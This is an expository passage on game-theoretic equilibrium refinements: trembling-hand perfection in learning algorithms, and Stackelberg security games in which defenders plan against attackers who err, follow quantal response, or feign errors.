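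Adding trembles to such a method is simple. With three actions and a minimum probability of 0.01, the program reserves 0.01 for each action and the algorithm distributes the other 0.97. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm did this with CFR in 2017. The same year, Kroer and colleagues used a smoothing method. It replaces each player's abrupt best response with a gradual one, which an entropy term keeps close to an even mixture.

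Both methods converge to a Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game with that fixed tremble, not to a perfect equilibrium of the original game. In five-rank Leduc hold'em, trembles barely slowed the smoothing method at first, but its exploitability stopped falling once it had solved the perturbed game. The largest regret at any decision point, however, was about a hundredth of its value without trembles. Trembles between 0.005 and 0.01 worked best. At 0.001, the program learned slowly in rarely reached parts of the tree, and at 0.05 or more, the forced mistakes kept regret high.

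A learning algorithm can reach an exact extensive-form perfect equilibrium only if the trembles shrink as learning continues. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) presents the first learning algorithm proven to reach one. "Last-iterate" means that the players' current strategies converge. In many older methods, the current strategies keep cycling and only their average over all rounds converges.

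### Learning with an entropy term

In matching pennies, if one player shows heads more often, the other responds, the first responds to that, and their play cycles. Adding a payoff term that pulls each player towards a fixed reference strategy dampens these cycles. If the reference strategy is an even mixture, this can be the entropy term behind the logit rule.

Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced magnetic mirror descent in 2022, using the term "magnet" for the reference strategy. In a zero-sum normal-form game, the players' strategies converge to a logit QRE if the magnet gives every action equal probability and its pull stays constant. To approach a Nash equilibrium instead, the program must weaken the pull or move the magnet.

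DeepNash, a DeepMind system that plays the board game Stratego, updates the reference repeatedly. It first approaches the solution of the game with the extra term, then uses that solution as the new reference and repeats the process. In the exact version of the method, the solutions converge to a Nash equilibrium of the original zero-sum game. DeepNash approximates this process with a neural network. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2025) studies similar payoff terms, which it calls "perturbation", for programs that learn from one sampled course of play at a time.

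The resulting Nash equilibrium need not be perfect, even in a zero-sum game. The table shows the first player's payoffs.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | 2 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 |

T weakly dominates B, so the only perfect equilibrium is (T, L). If the reference stays at an even mixture while its pull shrinks to zero, the first player still chooses B half the time in the limit, as happens with logit QRE in the similar game.

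Moving the reference helps only partly. Starting from even mixtures with a precision of λ = 1, the probability of T is 61% after the first stage, 65% after the second and 66% after the third, and then stays near 66%. The probability of R falls by more than half at each stage, so T's advantage disappears while the first player still sometimes plays B. With a minimum probability of 0.01 on R, T would keep an advantage of at least 0.02, and repeated stages would move the first player entirely to T, except for the player's own tremble.

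*Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2025) combines trembles with a moving reference in this way, but its payoff term uses squared distance instead of entropy. They prove that for any fixed tremble, the current strategy converges to an equilibrium of the perturbed game if each stage runs long enough. Whenever the largest regret at any decision point falls below a threshold, their program lowers both the tremble and the threshold. The intended limit, as the trembles go to zero, is an extensive-form perfect equilibrium.

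Starting with large trembles helps because the program learns very little from positions it rarely reaches. A position that requires three mistakes, each with probability 0.001, comes up once in a billion games. In three-card Goofspiel, a fixed tremble of 0.001 did not reduce the largest regret, while 0.1 reduced it quickly but left the strategy easy to exploit. The shrinking trembles did well on both measures across versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel and Liar's dice. But Ren and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each game. They also stopped at small positive trembles, so the resulting strategies only approximate perfect equilibria.

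## How should a defender plan for an attacker who errs?

Most of the algorithms in the previous section are for games in which neither player sees the other's strategy before choosing. Airport police cannot count on that, because anyone who watches them long enough can learn how often they patrol each terminal. In a security game, the defender therefore commits first to a set of patrol probabilities. The attacker observes these probabilities and picks a target without knowing where the guards will be that day. Programs based on this model have scheduled checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport and air marshals on US flights. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, note that such systems have typically assumed perfectly rational attackers.

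### Strong Stackelberg equilibrium

Suppose the defender has m guards and more than m targets. A plan gives each target a coverage, which is the probability that a guard is there. Each coverage lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to at most m. If the attacker picks a target with coverage c, each player's expected payoff is

c × (payoff if a guard is there) + (1 − c) × (payoff if not).

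A guard always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the game need not be zero-sum, because the two sides may value the targets differently.

In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), the defender chooses a plan that gives the highest payoff against an attacker who picks a best target given that plan and breaks ties in the defender's favour. The usual justification for the tie rule is that the defender can shift a little coverage to make the target the defender prefers strictly best for the attacker. A game may have many SSEs, but all of them give the defender the same payoff.

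*Refinement of Strong Stackelberg Equilibria in Security Games* (An, Tambe and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with two guards and three targets, which we can call a station, a museum and an airport.

| | Defender's payoff without a guard / with one | Attacker's payoff without a guard / with one |
|---|---|---|
| **Station** | 3 / 4 | 9 / 6 |
| **Museum** | 2 / 3 | 7 / 6 |
| **Airport** | 4 / 6 | 10 / 8 |

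An attack on a guarded airport gives the defender 6, the highest payoff available, so one guard always stays there. The attacker still gets 8 from the airport, and attacks it as long as the station gives no more than that. To keep the station's payoff that low, the second guard must be there at least one-third of the time. Against a perfect attacker, it doesn't matter what the second guard does the rest of the time, so the game has infinitely many SSEs.

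In one of these plans, the second guard is always at the station. In another, this guard spends three-quarters of the time at the station and one-quarter at the museum. Suppose the attacker cannot reach the airport, perhaps for lack of a ticket. Under the first plan, the attacker would get 7 at the museum and 6 at the station, so the attacker goes to the unguarded museum and the defender gets 2. Under the second, the attacker would get 6.75 at either target. The defender gets 3.75 if the attacker chooses the station and 2.25 if the attacker chooses the museum. Moving 0.01 of coverage from the station to the museum makes the attacker prefer the station and guarantees the defender 3.74.

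### Refinements that cost nothing

An and colleagues use this difference to choose among SSEs. They assume that each target has a small chance of being unavailable and that an attacker who cannot reach the best target moves on to the next best. Selten's trembles inspired the idea, but these attackers resemble the players in fall back proper equilibrium, who still optimise when their first choice is blocked. In the example, if the attacker instead slipped to the station and the museum equally often, both plans would give the defender an average of 3 after a slip, so the defender would have no reason based on trembles to prefer either.

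To compare two SSEs, list the defender's payoffs at the attacker's first choice, second choice and so on. One SSE dominates another if it has the higher payoff at the first place where the lists differ. The algorithm computes an SSE, fixes the coverage of the target the attacker picks, removes that target from the attacker's options and solves the game again. It also requires that no remaining target become more attractive than those already removed. In the example, it first fixes the airport's coverage at 1 and then divides the second guard's time 3 to 1 between the station and the museum.

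An and colleagues tested this on 100 random games with five guards and payoffs between 0 and 100. Refined plans gave the defender the same payoff as arbitrarily chosen SSEs when the attacker hit his first-choice target, and a much higher one when he hit his second to fifth choice. They also did better when the researchers added random noise to the attacker's payoffs, an error they had not designed the refinement to handle. With 250 targets, the general algorithm took 8 minutes, while a faster version for games without restrictions on the guards took 0.2 seconds.

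The general algorithm can fail when one guard's schedule covers several targets. *Equilibrium Refinement in Security Games with Arbitrary Scheduling Constraints* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a zero-sum example. A single guard can cover targets 1 and 3 together, target 2 alone or target 3 alone. If the attacked target is unguarded, the defender loses 3 for target 1 or 2 and 6 for target 3. If it is guarded, the defender loses nothing.

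| Probability of each schedule (1 and 3; 2; 3) | Expected loss at targets 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1, 2, 2 |

Both plans are SSEs, and the second is clearly better. But if the algorithm starts from the first plan and happens to fix the coverage of target 1, it can no longer improve that target and returns the first plan unchanged.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by fixing only targets that are among the attacker's best choices in *every* SSE, here targets 2 and 3. In zero-sum games this set is never empty. If two SSEs had no best target in common, a mixture of them would give the attacker less at every target than the best target gives under either SSE, so neither would have been optimal. With n targets, the method solves at most on the order of n³ linear programs, and in tests it needed about n². Games that are not zero-sum may have several such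 minimal sets, and the algorithm must then try each one.

In 100 random games with two guards, the refined plans improved the defender's payoff by 10–40% when the attacker did not attack their first-choice target. The plans did this partly by leaving the least attractive targets less protected. The simulated attackers always moved down their own ranking of targets, as the refinement assumes, so the results don't show how the plans would perform against people who misjudge the ranking.

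### Trembles when one player commits

Security games can also unfold over several moves, which creates a difficulty for Selten's method. In *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment*, Farina, Marchesi and colleagues (2018) consider a game in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The follower can opt out, which gives each player a payoff of 1. If the follower enters, the leader chooses between an outcome that gives the leader 10 and the follower 1, and one that gives both 0.

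The leader commits to the first outcome. The follower then gets 1 whether it enters or opts out, and under the tie rule it enters, so the leader gets 10 in the SSE. But if the leader trembles with probability 0.01, entering pays the follower 0.99, so the follower opts out and the leader gets 1. The same happens with any smaller tremble, so as the trembles vanish, the SSEs of the perturbed games converge to a profile in which the follower opts out, which is not an SSE of the original game. The leader cannot fix this by changing the commitment slightly, because the original commitment already gives the follower the most that entering can pay.

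For Nash equilibrium, by contrast, every limit of equilibria of perturbed games is an equilibrium of the original game. Farina and colleagues recover this property by dropping the assumption that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. They define a Stackelberg equilibrium as a commitment that is optimal under at least one tie-breaking rule, together with the follower's response under that rule. Equivalently, no other commitment guarantees the leader a higher payoff regardless of how the follower breaks ties. In the example, the limit qualifies because a follower who opts out whenever indifferent gives the leader a payoff of 1 under every commitment.

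For any pattern of vanishing trembles, the Stackelberg equilibria of the perturbed games have at least one limit, and every limit is a Stackelberg equilibrium of the original game. This is because a commitment that was better than the limit however the follower broke ties would remain better in perturbed games with small enough trembles. The property does not hold if we assume that ties always go in the leader's favor, or that they always go against the leader. Under the second assumption, an equilibrium may not exist.

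The trembles still rule out bad choices at points that equilibrium play never reaches, as Selten intended. In another of their games, the follower should stop immediately, which gives the leader 10. If the follower continues by mistake, the leader chooses between a payoff of 1 and a payoff of 0 for itself. Committing to take 0 is as good as committing to take 1 when there are no trembles, but only taking 1 is optimal when there are. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018), a follow-up, likewise requires a commitment to remain optimal at unreached points and to withstand small trembles by the opponent.

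In a zero-sum game, every Stackelberg equilibrium gives the leader the value of the game, which is easy to compute. For games that are not zero-sum, Farina and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game tree has a Stackelberg equilibrium, refined or not, that gives the leader at least a given payoff.

### Attackers who choose better targets more often

Refinements assume that the attacker almost always picks the best target. A defender who expects frequent errors can instead assume that the attacker follows the logit rule from QRE, known as quantal response, and choose the plan with the highest expected payoff against such an attacker. Only the attacker errs, because a computer works out the defender's plan.

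Yang and colleagues tested such plans in an online game modelled on the eight terminals of the Los Angeles airport. Players chose one of eight gates, three of which had guards. They saw the probability of a guard at each gate, the reward for success and the penalty for meeting a guard, and their choices affected their pay. At least 80 people played each version. The best estimate of λ was 0.76 from earlier data and 0.55 from new data. At 0.55, a gate worth 1 more than another is about 1.7 times as likely to attract an attack.

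The researchers compared quantal-response plans with three alternatives on seven sets of payoffs:

- a plan for perfectly rational attackers;
- maximin, which makes the defender's payoff at the worst target as high as possible;
- COBRA, a method from Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, which plans for the worst choice among near-optimal targets and also allows for people's biased reading of probabilities.

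The quantal-response plans did significantly better than maximin on all seven sets, better than the perfect-rationality plan on six and better than COBRA on five. Plans based on λ = 0.76 and λ = 0.55 performed about equally well. Maximin generally had the best worst-case result, but its average was low because it does not account for what attackers want.

COBRA's weakness was that it separated targets sharply into near-optimal ones and the rest. One gate offered attackers a reward of only 1 and a penalty of 10, so COBRA covered it at most 5% of the time. About 10% of players attacked it anyway, perhaps because they were almost certain to succeed, and the defender lost 6 with each successful attack. Ordinary quantal response can lead to a similar mistake, so Yang and colleagues added a term that makes the least-covered target more attractive to the attacker. In a second experiment, this significantly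 improved the results on two of four new sets of payoffs, both of which had a large penalty for the defender at the least-covered target.

### Does it help to model the attacker?

Soon after quantal response succeeded, *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) introduced a rival method called MATCH. It limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to β times the attacker's own loss, without predicting which mistakes attackers will make. With β = 1, if an attacker gives up 2 by choosing an inferior target, the defender's payoff can fall by at most 2. In experiments on more than 100 sets of payoffs, MATCH outperformed quantal response, even after the researchers re-estimated λ from ample data.

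Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded by changing what attackers care about. In their subjective-utility version (SUQR), the attacker does not multiply payoffs by probabilities. The attractiveness of a target is a weighted sum,

−9.85 × coverage + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty,

where the penalty is a negative number. This sum replaces λ times the expected payoff in the logit rule. Covering a gate 10 percentage points more often therefore reduces its odds of attack relative to any other gate by about 63%, whatever is behind it. The weights came from only 33 people playing ten games. On 100 other sets of payoffs, a statistical test found SUQR's predictions consistent with people's choices in 51% of cases, against 8% for ordinary quantal response.

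Nguyen and colleagues then compared SUQR plans with MATCH on 22 payoff sets. The table gives the number of sets on which one method earned the defender significantly more than the other.

| Attackers | SUQR better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
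| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts had served in an Israeli intelligence unit. Their estimated λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers, so they were more precise but far from perfect. The defender earned more with SUQR than with the perfect-rationality plan on all 22 sets, and significantly more on 19. With 24 targets, re-estimating the weights on fresh data increased SUQR's advantage.

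Part of that advantage came from the better description of attackers rather than quantal response itself. When the researchers gave MATCH the same subjective utilities and tuned β, SUQR was significantly better on only five sets and worse on three. They also chose payoffs for which the methods recommended clearly different plans, so the choice of method probably matters less in a typical game.

Opportunistic criminals may need a different model. In experiments, *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* found that combining SUQR with prospect theory, a psychological theory of risky choice, predicted behaviour better than SUQR alone.

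*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) identifies PROTECT, a system for protecting US ports, as the first use of quantal response in the field. But the experiments above measured the choices of volunteers who risked small sums of money, and a terrorist or smuggler may make different mistakes.

### When ties do not favour the defender

Rahman and colleagues apply quantal response to computer networks. The defender places a decoy, or honeypot, on one randomly chosen device, and the attacker picks a device to attack. Their main network has 16 devices with real security flaws, including three servers with the same flaw and two gateways that share another.

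The SSE plan makes these five devices equally attractive to the attacker. Such ties are common in SSEs because the defender improves the plan until another target is about to become more attractive than the intended one. Under the tie rule, the attacker picks the tied device that is best for the defender, who gets −76.92. A logit attacker instead picks all five equally often, because equal payoffs lead to equal probabilities at every λ, and the defender gets the average, about −77.4. The gap is much larger with an older scoring system for the flaws, under which nine devices tie, with defender payoffs from −63.1 to −91.7. The plan then yields about −80 instead of −63.1.

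The usual remedy, a small shift in coverage, does little against an attacker who errs. In the earlier example with the airport closed, moving 0.01 of coverage made the attacker's payoff 0.04 higher at the station than at the museum. A logit attacker with λ = 100 would then choose the station 55 times as often as the museum, but one with λ = 1 would choose it only 1.04 times as often. To steer a logit attacker, the defender has to create a payoff difference on the order of 1/λ.

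A quantal Stackelberg equilibrium accounts for the attacker's errors by choosing the defender's best plan against a logit attacker from the start. Its value to the defender approaches that of the SSE as λ grows, provided the defender can get arbitrarily close to the SSE payoff with commitments to which the attacker has a single best response. The value can fall before it rises. In an eight-device network, the defender could obtain −47.3 against a nearly random attacker with λ = 0.1, but only −51.2 against a moderately error-prone one with λ = 0.5, which was worse than the −48.9 it could obtain against a perfect attacker.

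Rahman and colleagues also tested what happens when the defender misjudges λ. They paired each of six assumed values with each of six true values, from 0.5 to 50, in two networks with two scoring systems each. The quantal plan beat the SSE plan in all 144 cases, but in the main game the gains were only 0.03 to 0.49, or at most about 0.6% of the defender's loss. The abstract reports gains of 46% to 175%, from a separate test of 25 variations of the 16-device game. These are hard to reconcile with the main results, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its consistency.

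### What if the error model is wrong?

In another test, the defender kept the plan for λ = 2 while facing 18 kinds of attacker, some of whom didn't follow the logit rule. The plan beat the SSE against 12 of them, including attackers with normally distributed payoff noise. The largest gain, 1.08, came against an attacker who chose whichever nearly optimal device hurt the defender most. Two results were effectively ties.

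The other four were losses of 0.12 to 0.24. Three were against attackers who best-respond but occasionally choose uniformly at random, as in Selten's model of lapses. The fourth was against an attacker who wrongly assumes the defender acts at random and best-responds to that assumption. Both kinds of attacker concentrate their deliberate attacks on one device, so the defender gains nothing by preparing for attacks spread across the tied devices.

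The three-target game shows how much can depend on the kind of error. The table gives the defender's expected payoff from four plans. In the fourth column, the attacker aims for the best target but 10% of the time attacks one of the other two instead, each equally often.

| Plan (coverage of station, museum, airport) | Perfect attacker | Airport unavailable | Random slips | Logit attacker, λ = 1 | Worst target |
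|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unrefined SSE** (1, 0, 1) | 6.00 | 2.00 | 5.70 | 4.84 | 2.00 |
| **Refined SSE** (0.75, 0.25, 1) | 6.00 | 3.75 | 5.70 | 4.91 | 2.25 |
| **Best against λ = 1** (0.84, 0.34, 0.82) | 5.64 | 2.34 | 5.39 | 4.98 | 2.34 |
| **Maximin** (0.21, 1, 0.79) | 5.58 | 3.21 | 5.33 | 4.36 | 3.00 |

The refinement loses nothing against a perfect attacker and needs no estimate of how often the attacker errs, but it can only choose among SSEs, so it has no effect when there is just one. Compared with the refined SSE, the quantal plan earns the defender 0.36 less against a perfect attacker and 0.07 more against a logit one. If those were the only two possibilities, the quantal plan would be worthwhile only if the defender were at least 83% sure of facing the logit attacker. The quantal plan also does poorly if the airport is unavailable, because it makes the museum the attacker's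 second choice.

Maximin requires no knowledge of the attacker, not even of their payoffs, but it gives the defender less in most columns. *Monotonic Maximin* proposes a compromise that plans for the worst attacker among those who choose targets that are better for them at least as often as worse ones. Regular QRE requires the same ordering, and the defender doesn't need to estimate λ to use it. In the three-target game, both SSEs guarantee 4 against every such attacker. No plan can guarantee more, because the defender averages at most 4 against an attacker who chooses completely at random. In computational experiments, monotonic maximin was significantly more robust against such attackers than SSE, maximin, MATCH and several logit models.

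### Attackers who feign errors

A defender who estimates λ from past attacks gives the attacker a reason to make mistakes on purpose, just as the poker opponent in an earlier section pretended to have a weakness. Suppose the defender in the three-target game starts with the refined SSE and a perfectly rational attacker imitates a logit attacker with λ = 1. Once convinced, the defender switches to the plan for λ = 1, which reduces the airport's coverage from 1 to 0.82. The attacker then attacks the airport every time and gets 8.36 instead of 8, while the defender's payoff falls from 6 to 5.64.

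While imitating errors, the attacker averages 7.54, which is 0.46 less than by always attacking the airport. The deception therefore benefits the attacker only if there are at least 1.3 later attacks for each one made during the pretence. If the defender never stopped learning, the attacker would have to keep imitating errors and would average 7.91 even under the new plan, less than the 8 available without deception. Deception is most dangerous to a defender who learns from a short period of observation and then leaves the plan unchanged.

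Attackers can also imitate someone with different goals, for instance by ignoring the target they value most until the guards move elsewhere. One defence is to commit in advance to a response to each pattern of behaviour, chosen so that the attacker gains less from imitation. If the defender knows the possible types of attacker, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the best such policy by a suitable measure of quality. If not, the defender can borrow from quantal response and deliberately respond less than optimally to the type the attacker appears to be. In simulations on random games, both approaches earned the defender significantly more than taking the attacker's behaviour at face value.
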